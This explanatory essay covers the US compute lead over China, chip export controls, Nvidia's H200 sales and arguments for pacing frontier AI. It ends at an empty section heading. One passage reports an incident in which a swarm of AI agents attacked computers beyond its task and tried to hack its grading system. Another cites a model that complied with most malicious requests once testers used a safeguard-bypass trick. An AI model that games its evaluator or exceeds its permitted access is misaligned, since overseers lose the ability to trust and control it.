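# The compute lead as a strategic asset, and how the size of the gap affects the risks of an AI race

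## What a compute lead is, and what it means to race

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United States has far more of it than China. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an explainer from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that writes about AI risk, puts the ratio at roughly 16 to 1, but the best Chinese models only about six months behind the best American ones. Politicians, companies and researchers disagree about how useful such a large hardware lead is. Some want to keep it as large as possible, some would sell China chips and accept a narrower gap, and some hold that no lead of any size makes a race for powerful AI safe. They disagree partly about facts about chips and partly about whether developers take more risks when a rival is close.

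### Why AI needs chips that few can make

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. To train one, a developer feeds it data in batches and corrects the numbers slightly after each batch. When a customer asks the finished model a question, chips run the question through those numbers, a step called inference. Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and AI chips can do many of these calculations at once. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the leading projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, each of which costs as much as a new car.

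Developers need chips for more than training. A popular model occupies chips for as long as people use it, and researchers need more for experiments to find better methods. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, emphasizes these experiments, arguing that a lab with more compute can try more ideas, so an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in algorithms.

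Counting chips can mislead because some are much more powerful than others. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 against 4.6 million in China, a ratio of about three to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio of total computing capacity at roughly ten to one. The two ratios differ partly because the American chips do more work apiece. Analysts therefore often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would do the same work.

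Very few firms can make the best chips. Four American firms, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of them, and Huawei designs the main Chinese line. The American firms rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the memory and processor in one package. To make the processors, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines.

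A shortage at any link in the supply chain holds up the rest. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the four American designers took more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. US rules keep Huawei from using TSMC, so it depends on a separate manufacturing chain. Its Ascend series made up about 6 percent of AI chips that year.

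This concentration gives the United States and its allies leverage, which they can use through export controls. These are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require the seller to get a licence first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its guide, *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, explains that they cover software and technology as well as goods, and apply to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. According to the bureau, whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end user and end use.

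The United States has applied export controls broadly to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022, and has changed them often. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200 (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Controls on sales also leave Chinese developers other options. They have rented chips in data centres abroad, which is known as remote access, and they can learn from American models without owning an American chip.

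### Four ways of being ahead

In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 percent. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) described a shortfall of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These figures are compatible with each other and with the ratio of 16 to 1 because each measures something different. Confusion over these measures has practical effects. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer.

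The compute lead is a ratio of resources, and it does not translate directly into better models. RAND compares a country's chips to a manufacturer's production lines. A firm with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products, sell in volume, or try out new ones cheaply. Similarly, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute can train one competitive model but cannot run as many experiments or serve as many customers. CSIS argues that the thing to watch is whether China can gather enough chips in a single lab, rather than national totals. It expects this to become harder if one frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030.

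The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best AI of the leader (the side that is ahead) and the best AI of the follower. Analysts state it in points or percent on a test, and its measured size depends heavily on which test they use. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, the gap will look small even if one model is much better at harder work.

The lag is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. A month of lag does not always correspond to the same gap in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance between automating machine learning engineering and surpassing human scientists, and about 3 months to cover the second half. At the end of that stretch, a follower three months behind the leader would be behind by half the whole distance.

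One side can have a huge compute lead while the other lags only a short time behind, for two reasons. First, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on China and technology, points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before. If every step took twice as much, 16 times the compute would yield only four extra steps. Second, the follower benefits from the leader's work. It can train its own model on the stronger model's outputs (distillation), read published research, steal secrets, or wait until the datasets that the leader bought at a premium become cheap. Together, these channels are called diffusion.

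Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped now. It can be longer or shorter than the lag. Suppose the leader stops at 130 points on some scale of ability when the follower is at 100, and both have been gaining 5 points a month. The follower is then 30 points and six months behind.

How quickly the follower catches up depends on where its 5 points a month came from. Say that 1 came from its own research and 4 from diffusion, and that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap because there is less left to copy. When the gap is down to 15 points, diffusion adds only 2 points a month and the follower gains 3 in total. It closes the first 15 points in just under four months and the last 15 in more than eight, so catching up takes about twelve months. Suppose instead that the follower, also six months behind, copies nothing from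 the leader but keeps opening new data centres. It gains 5 points in the first month, 6 in the second, 7 in the third, and so on. After four months it has made up 26 points, and it draws level before the middle of the fifth.

Gan derives a formula for how long the follower that copies takes to catch up once the leader stops. Let δ be the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ. In the example, δ is 4/30 and u is 4, which gives 12.1 months. As u approaches zero, catch-up time approaches the plain lag of six months.

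In Gan's full model, which adds growing compute, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, and 4.4 months if it has the leader's compute and no diffusion. The 12 months are an input that Gan took from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where a group of forecasters judges that the American lead is 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 81 percent is the value that makes the model consistent with those judgements, and nobody has measured it. ChinaTalk's essay gives a similar number for the lag itself, rather than the time needed to catch up, estimating that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American ones.

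### Safety and speed

American politicians often use "race" for the whole competition with China. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and aims for global dominance. Anthropic objects that the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and expects an ongoing contest instead. Race models and much of the debate about safety need a narrower sense, in which racing means developing AI as fast as possible, sacrificing some safety, for fear that the rival will be first. Two countries can compete hard without racing in this sense. The opposite is pacing, in which developers deliberately slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

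Safety takes time and compute. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but its rivals keep advancing in the meantime. It can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it then forgoes the revenue of a general launch. AI Futures Project notes that large amounts of compute go into close monitoring of models in use and into some alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Safer designs may also be less efficient, for instance if a developer rules out long chains of reasoning that people cannot interpret. In Gan's model, a developer divides all its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed gives half to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

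Going slowly is not automatically safer. Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given ability, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Delay gives safety researchers time to reduce both dangers, but it also adds months of exposure at each level of ability. It lowers the total risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh that added exposure.

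A developer that neglects safety also endangers itself, since accidents such as a loss of control over an AI system would not stop at a border. It may still neglect safety, because the winner keeps the benefits of being first while everyone shares the harm of an accident. Each developer therefore weighs its whole gain against only its own part of the loss. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), treats this shared danger and the contest for the prize as separate parts of the pressure to race. A developer also has less reason to be cautious when it expects its rival to neglect safety, because holding back would remove only its own share of the danger and it might lose the prize as well.

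*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race among companies in which one announces a breakthrough and the others rush out their own releases, cutting short planned evaluations. All end up spending less on safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. A government can sometimes stop this at home by regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this is harder between states, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressing this fear on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark shows a reluctance to stop, but a government can refuse to stop without cutting its safety work. How far developers lower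 their standards under pressure is an empirical question.

### The question in three parts

Warnings about a narrow gap often focus on the leader, who has a position to lose. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would put more pressure on both American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing, and would make governments hesitate to regulate. But the follower's reasons differ from the leader's. A follower far behind may gamble because it can't win by working carefully, or it may give up on winning and have no reason to hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a laboratory game tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option.

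A smaller gap can affect the leader's risk-taking, the follower's risk-taking and the overall chance of an accident in different ways, so each is a separate question. Suppose that narrowing the gap raises the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent but lowers the follower's from 20 to 10 percent, because the follower no longer feels desperate. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 28 to 23.5 percent, even though the leader has become more reckless. If the follower's risk stays at 20 percent instead, the overall chance rises to 32 percent.

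In one case in Gan's model, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own risk but raises the total. The leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent if one ignores the follower. With the follower racing, the chance that either side causes one rises from 80 to 97 percent, and the follower's part of that total rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. The ceiling slows the leader mostly at the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. The 75 percent is a scenario assumption that Gan treats as the upper end of a range. The result also assumes that the first side to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower remains dangerous until it also finishes, the total is 99 percent with or without the ceiling.

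## The case for keeping the lead as large as possible

If slowing down lets a less careful follower catch up, one remedy is to widen the gap first. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued for this since 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the company's head of national security urged a Senate subcommittee to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra, 2025).

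The case combines three claims, and people can accept one without the others. The security claim is that whoever has the most capable AI gains military, cyber and economic power. The breathing-room claim is that a leader far ahead can slow down for safety without losing its lead. The bargaining claim is that a rival that is behind has more reason to negotiate.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it asks for, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Karpf also noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

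### What a lead would protect

Amodei compares advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he described it as ten million people who could each match a Nobel laureate in any field. He expected such a workforce to help a state's economic growth and science, and probably also its intelligence work and control of drone swarms.

In *2028*, Anthropic also argues that AI could carry out surveillance and repression for authoritarian governments, which have always needed people to do that work and have been limited by that need. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would become a lead in other technologies.

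The best evidence for the security claim comes from cybersecurity. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

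There is less evidence that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, a claim Amodei illustrates with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that drones also require minerals, factories and organised military units, and argues that a lead matters only when it gives one side an ability the other cannot counter. Chhabra's estimate that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's lends this objection some support. Chhabra treats the figure as a warning, because a country with more factories could make more use of powerful AI once it had it.

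### Two scenarios for 2028

Chhabra names energy, talent and compute as the critical resources for frontier AI, and argues that China is meaningfully behind only in compute. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. He therefore calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor Washington can control. Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, starts from the same view and describes two ways the next two years could go.

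In the favourable scenario, the United States tightens its export controls, acts against smuggling and remote access, and disrupts distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. When an American developer makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democratic governments use that time to set rules for AI, and their security teams use it to fix vulnerabilities. More countries choose American AI, which gives the United States a larger market and more allies in setting standards.

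In the unfavourable scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese state spreads them quickly through its economy and armed forces, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres abroad. China gains ground with slightly weaker models because it puts them to use faster. Anthropic thus accepts that having the best model is not enough, but still considers model capability the most important part of the competition, ahead of adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability.

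Anthropic writes that it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but gives no calculation for that range. That lead would be two to four times the current one of about six months.

### Buying time for safety

Amodei made the breathing-room argument in the ChinaTalk interview, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His main fear was a race between evenly matched powers. He argued that if the United States and China were level at every stage, each would find it rational to keep going because the technology had so much economic and military value. Each would also have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe.

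American law does not bind Chinese developers, so opponents of AI safety laws in the United States often argue that China would jump ahead if American developers slowed down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct" and concluded that the United States needed a lead over China before it could be careful.

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, which is what the lead is for. Export controls widen the gap without reducing that time, which is why Amodei prefers them. In his example, a country that is two years ahead could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead.

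In January 2026, Amodei had only a small slowdown in mind. *The Adolescence of Technology* described a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully, but called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

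He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek coordination with China.

According to Bauschard, Amodei also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects could pull ahead. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and the follower advances at a steady pace. If the leader drops to half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the two are level after two years. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts four years. It would last longer if the follower depended heavily on diffusion, as ChinaTalk's essay on a slowdown argues China does.

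Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In November he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Unless China slowed down too, the United States could take one extra year at most before losing its lead. Export controls are therefore essential to his plan, but they may work too slowly. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects them to widen the lead over the next three to five years, while the swarm he fears could exist by the autumn of 2027.

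### Who has to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule tying progress in capability to progress in safety. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the last element would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

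Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. It chose a 14-day waiting period, and it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China that he described.

But the delay did not use up that much of the American lead, because other American developers kept working. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic lost ground mainly to American competitors, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead over China gives an American company time to be careful only if its domestic competitors also slow down, so the breathing-room argument depends as much on domestic law as on export controls.

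Amodei acknowledges a similar problem in Anthropic's own strategy. He believes a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but also that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Bargaining from ahead

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and argues that they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in capability. In its favourable scenario, the lead gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. The paper does not explain what Washington would offer or threaten. Perhaps a government that expects to stay behind gives up less by accepting limits than one that expects to overtake its rival, which would give up a chance of winning. By the same reasoning, though, a larger lead gives the leader more to lose from an agreement.

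In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things 10 percent safer, which was worth having, but that a larger agreement would need compelling evidence of a danger to every country. His September essay was more ambitious. Kumari's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express summarises its proposals as ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Kumari adds that Amodei wanted any agreement either to have strong verification or to be limited enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. He would keep the export controls during the talks.

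Beijing's first response was hostile. KPBS reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that a foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But later that month the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The American lead was then a matter of months, so small agreements do not seem to require the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, though larger ones might.

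### Leading to slow down and leading to win

Amodei wrote in September that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but the two differ over what an American lead is for. Bessent told an audience that month that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," and KPBS reported that he dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

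If losing to China were the only serious danger, those who want to keep the lead as large as possible would be right. Every month spent on caution would bring China closer, and the United States could not spare any of its lead. Amodei also worries that American developers could lose control of their own AI, a danger that a larger lead does not remove. He would therefore give up some protection against China for more protection against such an accident. Who is right depends on how likely an accident is if developers work at full speed, and comparing the two countries' models cannot settle that.

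David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to get rules that suited it (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). A spokesperson for Anthropic told the same reporter that the company agreed with Trump on the importance of winning the AI race.

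Officials accept some safety measures. In October 2026 Bessent criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Amodei also credits the White House with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators. The sharpest disagreement is over whether to slow down deliberately.

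People who want to win the race do not always want stricter controls. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in the same month that Chhabra urged senators to resist exports of chips in that class. Amodei now supports three bills to tighten the rules, which thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

### Three premises

The case assumes that the United States can hold its lead. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, long after the period he considers critical, which ends by 2030 at the latest. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite four years of controls. Anthropic attributes this largely to smuggling, remote access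 and distillation. If their progress owes more to published research and their own ingenuity, closing those loopholes will gain less time than Anthropic hopes.

The breathing-room claim also depends on Americans using the lead to improve safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a company doing so. No law yet requires its competitors to do the same, and some critics doubt that Washington would ever consider a lead large enough to use this way.

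Finally, the case for a large lead assumes that the follower will not respond by taking greater risks. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard fears that Beijing might instead move against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. A follower could also take more risks in its own laboratories. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese developers reaching dangerous capabilities first, but they do not show whether those developers would become more or less careful if they fell further behind.

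## The case for selling chips and accepting a narrower gap

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees with Anthropic that the United States must lead in AI, but thinks selling chips to China helps the United States lead. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* gives the full text of his December 1, 2026 statement to Congress. Huang argued that America does best when other countries build their AI on American hardware, because American companies gain customers and Washington gains a say in who gets the most advanced technology. He warned against letting China take the lead in AI, as in his view the United States did with 5G mobile networks.

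Huang accepts that national security must limit chip sales, and he wants Americans to get the best chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. China would still gain computing power, and the gap would probably narrow. Most supporters of these sales accept that in exchange for trade and influence, and few of them claim that a narrower gap makes AI safer.

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in China, where Huang has put the AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). At a December 2026 Senate hearing on how restricted chips reach China, he conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as KIOS reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Senators of both parties attacked the company's record, but their criticism does not settle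 whether the strategy would work.

### Why Washington approved the H200

President Trump gave mainly economic reasons for allowing H200 sales in his announcement of December 8, 2025 (*Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, reposted by TrumpDailyPosts, 2025). He said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, and that the government would take 25 percent. He also complained that the previous administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" chips that nobody wanted.

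Officials also saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, and selling it nothing, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). They thought selling nothing would help Huawei. David Sacks had argued in July that the United States should withhold its best chips from China but take market share from Huawei, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). Two further justifications were that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips and that Huawei, in officials' judgment, already offered systems of comparable power by linking hundreds of weaker processors (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

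Whether the H200 counts as an old chip depends on what it is compared with. The Institute for Progress, a think tank Dawn cites, estimated that Blackwell was only about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training, though five times as fast at inference. The H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip China could legally buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) found that Huawei did not plan a better chip than the H200 until the end of 2027. It calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

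The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had proposed more limited sales that August. The United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and would cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's. China is already at that cap if RAND's estimate of a 10 to 1 ratio is right, but if the United States has 16 times China's computing power, China is at about 6 percent and could expand by more than half before reaching the cap.

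### Can a seller keep China dependent?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the dependence argument bluntly. He told CNBC in July 2025 that Washington should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which includes chips and the software that runs on them (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). In fuller remarks that Quartz published, he said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build so that China kept buying.

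Switching from Nvidia to a rival's chips is hard because developers must adapt and retest programs they have written and tuned for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek delayed a model after struggling to get Huawei's chips to work for training. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, published by Hindustan Times, reports that after four years of export controls, China's top labs still used Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, particularly in the intensive early stages of training.

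This dependence is real but hard to use as leverage. Chips already sold keep working, so Washington can threaten to cut off only future supplies. A buyer who expects such a threat can stockpile chips and develop substitutes. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance appear to have built large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the speakers ask how "addicted" China would let itself become and whether Washington could exploit that dependence later.

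Beijing has answered part of that question by discouraging purchases. Senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark "insulting", according to OODA Loop, and by about August 2025 the government had in effect blocked the H20. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese officials summoned technology companies in January 2026 and told them not to buy it unless necessary. Customs agents were told that the chip could not enter the country. The Standard, which reported these instructions, also says that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each. Those orders were worth about $54 billion, and Nvidia had 700,000 of the chips in stock.

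Lutnick told senators in April that Beijing had kept companies from buying the chips because it wanted them to invest in the domestic industry (The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China, Lutnick says*). Nvidia later made what it called limited shipments, but stopped them in November. By then Washington had licensed nearly 900,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties (WFTV, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

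The Council on Foreign Relations offered another explanation in December 2025, arguing that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a ploy to get something better. But Beijing then restricted the H200 as well, which fits a drive for independence more easily, though it could still have been holding out for Blackwell. Huang said in the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) that China would not accept degraded chips, so America should offer competitive ones. The H200 is a full-strength chip of an older generation, so Beijing's resistance to it counts against his view.

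The refusals weaken the dependence argument but don't refute it. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was willing to leave them short of computing power. Sacks acknowledged the problem within days of Trump's announcement. He said the plan had been to take market share from Huawei with older chips, and that "the Chinese government has figured that out".

### A protected market for Huawei

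Sellers also argue that controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they must buy from Huawei. Their orders pay for Huawei's next chips, and their engineers help fix its software. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, called the controls "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, saying they now had the whole home market (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*).

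Chan (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chan told a House committee that American restrictions in Trump's first term and in 2022 and 2023 shocked Chinese policymakers into making self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese firms had nearly 41 percent in 2025.

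However, market share is poor evidence of faster production. If Chinese firms make 40 of every 100 chips sold in China, and imports then fall from 60 to 5, the domestic share rises to 89 percent even though Chinese firms make no more chips than before. The bank UBS forecasts a rise of about that size by 2028, which could come partly from real growth in production and partly from a lack of foreign chips.

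Opponents of sales reply that Huawei has plenty of customers and too few chips. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Huawei could have produced 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Its manufacturer, SMIC, also lacks the best lithography machines. More orders cannot quickly fix either shortage. By this reasoning, renewed Nvidia sales would add to China's chip supply and do little to reduce Huawei's output in the short run.

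Amodei doubts that chip sales to China would slow Huawei even in later years. In January 2026 he wrote that China would develop its own chips "one way or another", and that American sales would give it a boost in the meantime. China's ambitions predate the controls. Chan notes that in 2014 it already planned to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. In the week that Trump approved H200 sales to China, Beijing was considering incentives of up to $70 billion for domestic chipmakers.

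But orders and subsidies can overcome a shortage of machines if they last long enough. Paul Triolo, a technology policy expert at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Pak that Chinese supply could start to catch up with demand in 2027, because companies had spent four years developing replacements for the tools they could not buy. Chan concludes that controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. The choice therefore depends heavily on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens by 2030, as Amodei expects, a stronger Huawei in 2035 matters little compared with a larger lead today, but it could matter a great deal if the competition lasts for decades.

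The best evidence would be a comparison of Huawei's output with and without competition from Nvidia. If weak demand were holding Huawei back, Nvidia's return would leave Huawei with unsold chips and less money to invest. If Huawei were instead limited by its supply of chipmaking machines and memory, it would sell everything it could make in either case. The shortage in 2026 supports the second explanation for now, but Beijing kept Nvidia's H200 from competing on a scale that would have tested the first.

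Washington's decision in November 2026 to restrict remote access is a partial test of whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking. If it does, China's output of computing power should grow faster than forecasters expected before the rule. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. Success would show that a leading lab can do without Nvidia even for large training runs.

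### Revenue, allies and wider use

Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls do more harm than good. He estimates the disruption to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects smaller research budgets to hurt them for a decade. Bloomberg Intelligence's smaller estimate, for the H200 alone, was about $10 billion a year in Chinese sales. The government's 25 percent share would be about $2.5 billion a year.

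Losing sales to China matters less when a company can sell all its chips elsewhere. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that analysts worry new H200s for China would use manufacturing capacity that could serve American customers. The administration made adequate American supply a condition of the sales, which addresses the concern if officials enforce it. But the condition also limits how much revenue sales to China can add while chips are scarce. Toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials might gain more from open trade, though their machines would relieve the shortage that holds Huawei back.

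Controls also strain relations with other countries. Triolo writes that the American rules of October 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, and that China retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, China's Commerce Ministry objected in November 2026 that the new remote-access rule interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Selling H200s would not remove most of these problems. The Dutch and Japanese governments would still face American rules on their own companies' machines.

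Another argument for accepting a narrower gap is that how widely people use AI matters more than the number of chips. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, adoption and robots than about reaching human-level AI first. Chinese labs release many models that anyone can download and adapt, and Airbnb uses one from Alibaba for customer service. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Global Times that the gap between the two countries' best models could last for quite some time, but that China could match or beat the United States at making AI affordable.

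But wide use of AI also requires chips for inference. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the same newspaper that inference was the H200's main strength. If adoption decides the competition, selling H200s could help China where it is strongest. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that Chinese cloud companies could put American chips into data centres abroad and compete with American ones, which would spread American hardware without American models. Chan would keep Washington's controls but use them selectively, and put more effort into energy, open models and research at home.

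### Something for both sides to lose

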